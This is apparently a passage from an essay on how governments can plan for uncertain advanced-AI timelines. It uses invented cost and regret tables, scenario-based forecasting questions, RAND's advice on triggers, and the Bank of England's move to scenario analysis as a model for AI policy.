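Acting in stages is cheapest if advanced AI arrives in the 2030s, because the government learns what it needs to know before it spends the rest of the money. But if advanced AI arrives in 2027, the second stage comes too late to prevent much of the damage.

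One way to choose is to compare expected costs, calculated by multiplying each cost by the probability of that future and adding up the results. Someone who expects AI soon might give the three futures probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, while a sceptic might give them 5%, 15% and 80%.

A planner can also compare policies by their regrets, which requires no probabilities. The regret of a policy in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best policy for that future. For example, if progress levels off, acting now costs £30 billion and waiting costs nothing, so the regret of acting now is £30 billion. A cautious planner picks the policy whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest.

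| Policy | Expected cost if AI is probably near | Expected cost for the sceptic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | **35** | 30.5 | 30 |
| Wait | 62 | **11** | 60 |
| Act in stages | 38 | 14 | **20** |

The lowest figure in each column is in bold, and it belongs to a different policy in each. But acting in stages costs only £3 billion more than the best policy under either set of probabilities. If the sceptic is wrong about the odds, waiting costs £27 billion more than acting now.

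The government may not need precise probabilities either. If the chance of arrival in the 2030s stays at 30%, acting in stages has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of arrival in 2027 is between 2% and 42.5%. A minister who puts the chance of a 2027 arrival at 5% should therefore choose the same policy as one who puts it at 40%.

Choosing by largest regret ignores probability, so it would still favour stages even if everyone were 99% sure that progress would level off. A planner who wanted to minimise the highest possible cost, rather than the largest regret, would act now, because that policy never costs more than £40 billion.

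Central bankers face a similar choice when they set interest rates. Pill (2026), the Bank of England's chief economist, compares weighting scenarios by probability with minimising the damage in the worst case. Small changes in the probabilities usually change the best policy only slightly, but in some conditions they change it sharply. In the invented example, the best choice changes at probabilities of 2% and 42.5%, but is the same at 15% as at 25%. Forecasters should therefore help ministers judge whether the probability is above or below each of those two thresholds.

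### Turning scenarios into forecasting questions

Planners can use scenarios to decide what to prepare for, and forecasts to judge which scenario is becoming more likely. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to combine the two. Planners first write a set of scenarios. For each one, they ask what people would see in the next year or two if that scenario were unfolding, and turn the answers into forecasting questions that can be scored. They use clusters of questions because a single event is rarely enough to show which scenario is unfolding.

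A department could start with the British scenarios. The Government Office for Science sorts its five scenarios into three trajectories, according to whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. The department could give these trajectories odds because they are mutually exclusive, unlike the full scenarios. Suppose it starts with the odds below and asks whether AI will do more than half of the research at a leading AI company by the end of next year. All the numbers are invented.

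| Trajectory | Odds now | Chance of "yes" on this trajectory | Odds after "yes" | Odds after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed | 30% | 5% | 5% | 42% |
| Continued | 50% | 30% | 46% | 52% |
| Taken off | 20% | 80% | 49% | 6% |

The question is useful because the chance of "yes" differs so much between the trajectories. If it were 30% on all three, the answer would leave the odds of each trajectory unchanged. The department's own estimates work out to a 32.5% chance of "yes", so if good forecasters start saying 60%, it has a warning before the answer is known.

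Planners also need to know whether a policy would help. Sarma and colleagues think leaders have underused forecasts partly because leaders can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether their actions would change it. They recommend asking how the forecast changes with the policy. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a cyberattack that does £50 billion of damage at 20% without a new security rule and 14% with it. The rule then prevents £3 billion of damage on average, and is worth having if it costs less than that.

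As with any conditional forecast, this calculation works only if the rule causes the difference. Organisers can help by asking forecasters to imagine that the government chose by lottery whether to adopt the rule.

### RAND's advice on AI

Three of Sarma and colleagues' eight recommendations are about how leaders should use forecasts. They want governments to treat AGI forecasts as a reason to make contingency plans, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want leaders to link forecasts to actual decisions and to set clear triggers for reassessing their plans.

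The right trigger depends on the policy:

- **Security:** Governments should respond when a dangerous capability exists, even if no product includes it yet, and should plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- **Research and skills:** Governments should invest steadily, because stopping and starting with each new forecast wastes money.
- **Jobs:** Governments can wait for changes in employment, wages or productivity before they pay for large programmes. But they have to build the benefit systems and training capacity in advance, which can take years.

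Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers: AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Either would mean planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines.

Both examples need more detail before a government could use them. An AI that completes such projects half the time is very different from one that does so 99% of the time, and METR's nearly saturated tests may not distinguish between them. Only the companies can accurately measure the share of research that AI has automated, and METR's report on Anthropic showed how much of that evidence may stay secret. Sarma and colleagues want companies to agree on standard measurements, but recognise that each company may hesitate to publish its figures if its competitors don't publish theirs.

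Their other recommendations would improve the evidence. They want funders to support a wider range of forecasting methods, independent checks on influential models, and new AI tests run by people outside the companies. They also want monitoring much more often than once a year.

They warn, however, against tripwires that automatically set off a fixed response, because people often disagree about what a threshold means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. This warning is consistent with their call for clear triggers if a trigger requires a review by a fixed date and leaves the outcome open.

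### The Bank of England changes its practice

The Bank of England has done more than most institutions to reduce its reliance on a single forecast. In August 2021 it expected inflation to peak at about 4%, but inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022. In July 2023 its governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for Monetary Policy making and communication* (2024), the Bank announced his 12 recommendations and promised to act on all of them.

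Bernanke advised the Bank of England to publish alternative scenarios regularly alongside its central forecast. MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* reports that he also wanted it to stop highlighting its central forecast in a single fan chart, which surrounds a forecast with bands that widen over time. The Bank adopted the scenarios but kept the fan charts for the time being. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Bank planned to rely more on the central forecast in calm periods and on other evidence, including scenarios, in turbulent ones.

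War in the Middle East soon pushed up energy prices. The Bank of England's April 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* contained three scenarios and no central forecast. The scenarios differed in how far energy prices would rise and how strongly wages and other prices would follow. Their inflation projections for the second quarter of 2027 were 2.9%, 3.2% and 5.6%. Staff also worked out how interest rates might have to change in each scenario.

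Energy prices kept rising, and by November the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) projected inflation of about 5% for the same quarter. That was much closer to the harshest scenario than to the two milder ones, which the Bank's short-term projection in April had matched. Because it had included the harshest scenario, the Bank had already examined a situation close to the one it now expects.

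It is harder to show that the scenarios improved the Bank's decisions. The committee that sets interest rates held them at 3.75% in April and July, then raised them to 4% in November, and it might have done the same with a single forecast. The Bank also brought back a central forecast in its July *Monetary Policy Report* and kept it in November alongside two scenarios. Aikman and Barwell (2026) note that Bernanke's review left open whether the committee should publish its preferred path of interest rates. Without that path, outsiders can see what the Bank's models imply for each scenario, but not what the committee intends to do.

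### Late triggers, timid plans and ignored warnings

A signpost is useless if it appears too late for anyone to respond. When a measure grows exponentially, planners can calculate how early to set the trigger:

trigger level = danger level / 2^(L/d)

Here L is the time needed to notice the signpost, agree on a response and carry it out, and d is the measure's doubling time. Suppose a government needs a year and wants to be ready when AI can do month-long tasks (about 170 hours of work). If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, so the trigger should be about 21 hours. If they double every three months, the trigger should be about 11 hours, which METR's estimate of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview already exceeds. If the trigger were RAND's example of projects lasting several weeks, the government would have about four months' warning at most.

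The speed of AI progress can also change the choice of policy. In the invented example, acting in stages costs £60 billion if AI arrives in 2027. If progress were so fast that the second stage achieved almost nothing, and the cost rose to £75 billion, the largest regret of acting in stages would be £35 billion, and acting now would become the cautious choice.

Early triggers produce more false alarms, so the first steps they set off should be cheap and reversible. The Bank of England faces the same trade-off. In April it warned that if it waited until it was certain that higher energy prices were feeding into wages, the effect might already be entrenched. In November it raised interest rates while the evidence of such effects was still limited.

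Some preparations cannot be ready by 2027, whatever triggers them. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest forecasts are right, there will be no time for much of what they recommend, and they advise starting immediately with the quickest measures. Zvi Mowshowitz has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if it arrives in 2027, and concludes that the world needs more time. He also thinks that a plan is bad if it works only when the crucial events happen in 2027. Slowing AI development would give slower preparations a chance to work, but it also has drawbacks, and a government should test it as it would any other policy.

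Planning for every future is expensive. Money spent on unlikely dangers cannot be spent on present problems, and heavy rules can favour large companies over small ones. Sarma and colleagues also argue that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Planners can address these objections by working out how much a precaution costs. In the invented example, acting in stages costs £3 billion more than the best policy under either set of probabilities, which looks like reasonable insurance against being wrong about the odds. If it cost £20 billion more, it probably would not. Planners should also include futures in which overreaction does the harm, or their tests will always favour more precaution.

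A staged plan can also do too little. Half a flood wall may protect part of a city, but some measures against dangerous AI may achieve little unless they are complete. For example, if only half of the leading companies agree to slow down, the others may overtake them. In such cases a government may do better to choose between full action and none.

Leaders may also ignore a signpost that works. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests whose designers expected them to stay hard for years, yet Sarma and colleagues note that no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Even a legal duty to act may not be enough, as the European Commission's delay in updating its computing-power threshold shows.

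The Bank of England's procedures make a warning harder to ignore. Its interest-rate committee votes eight times a year, so even a decision to leave rates unchanged is recorded. Since November 2025 the minutes have included space for each member to explain their view on the day of the decision. A government could set up a similar committee for AI, with published signposts and a fixed date for responding to each one. Members could still decide not to act, but they would have to give their reasons in public while others still had time to challenge them.
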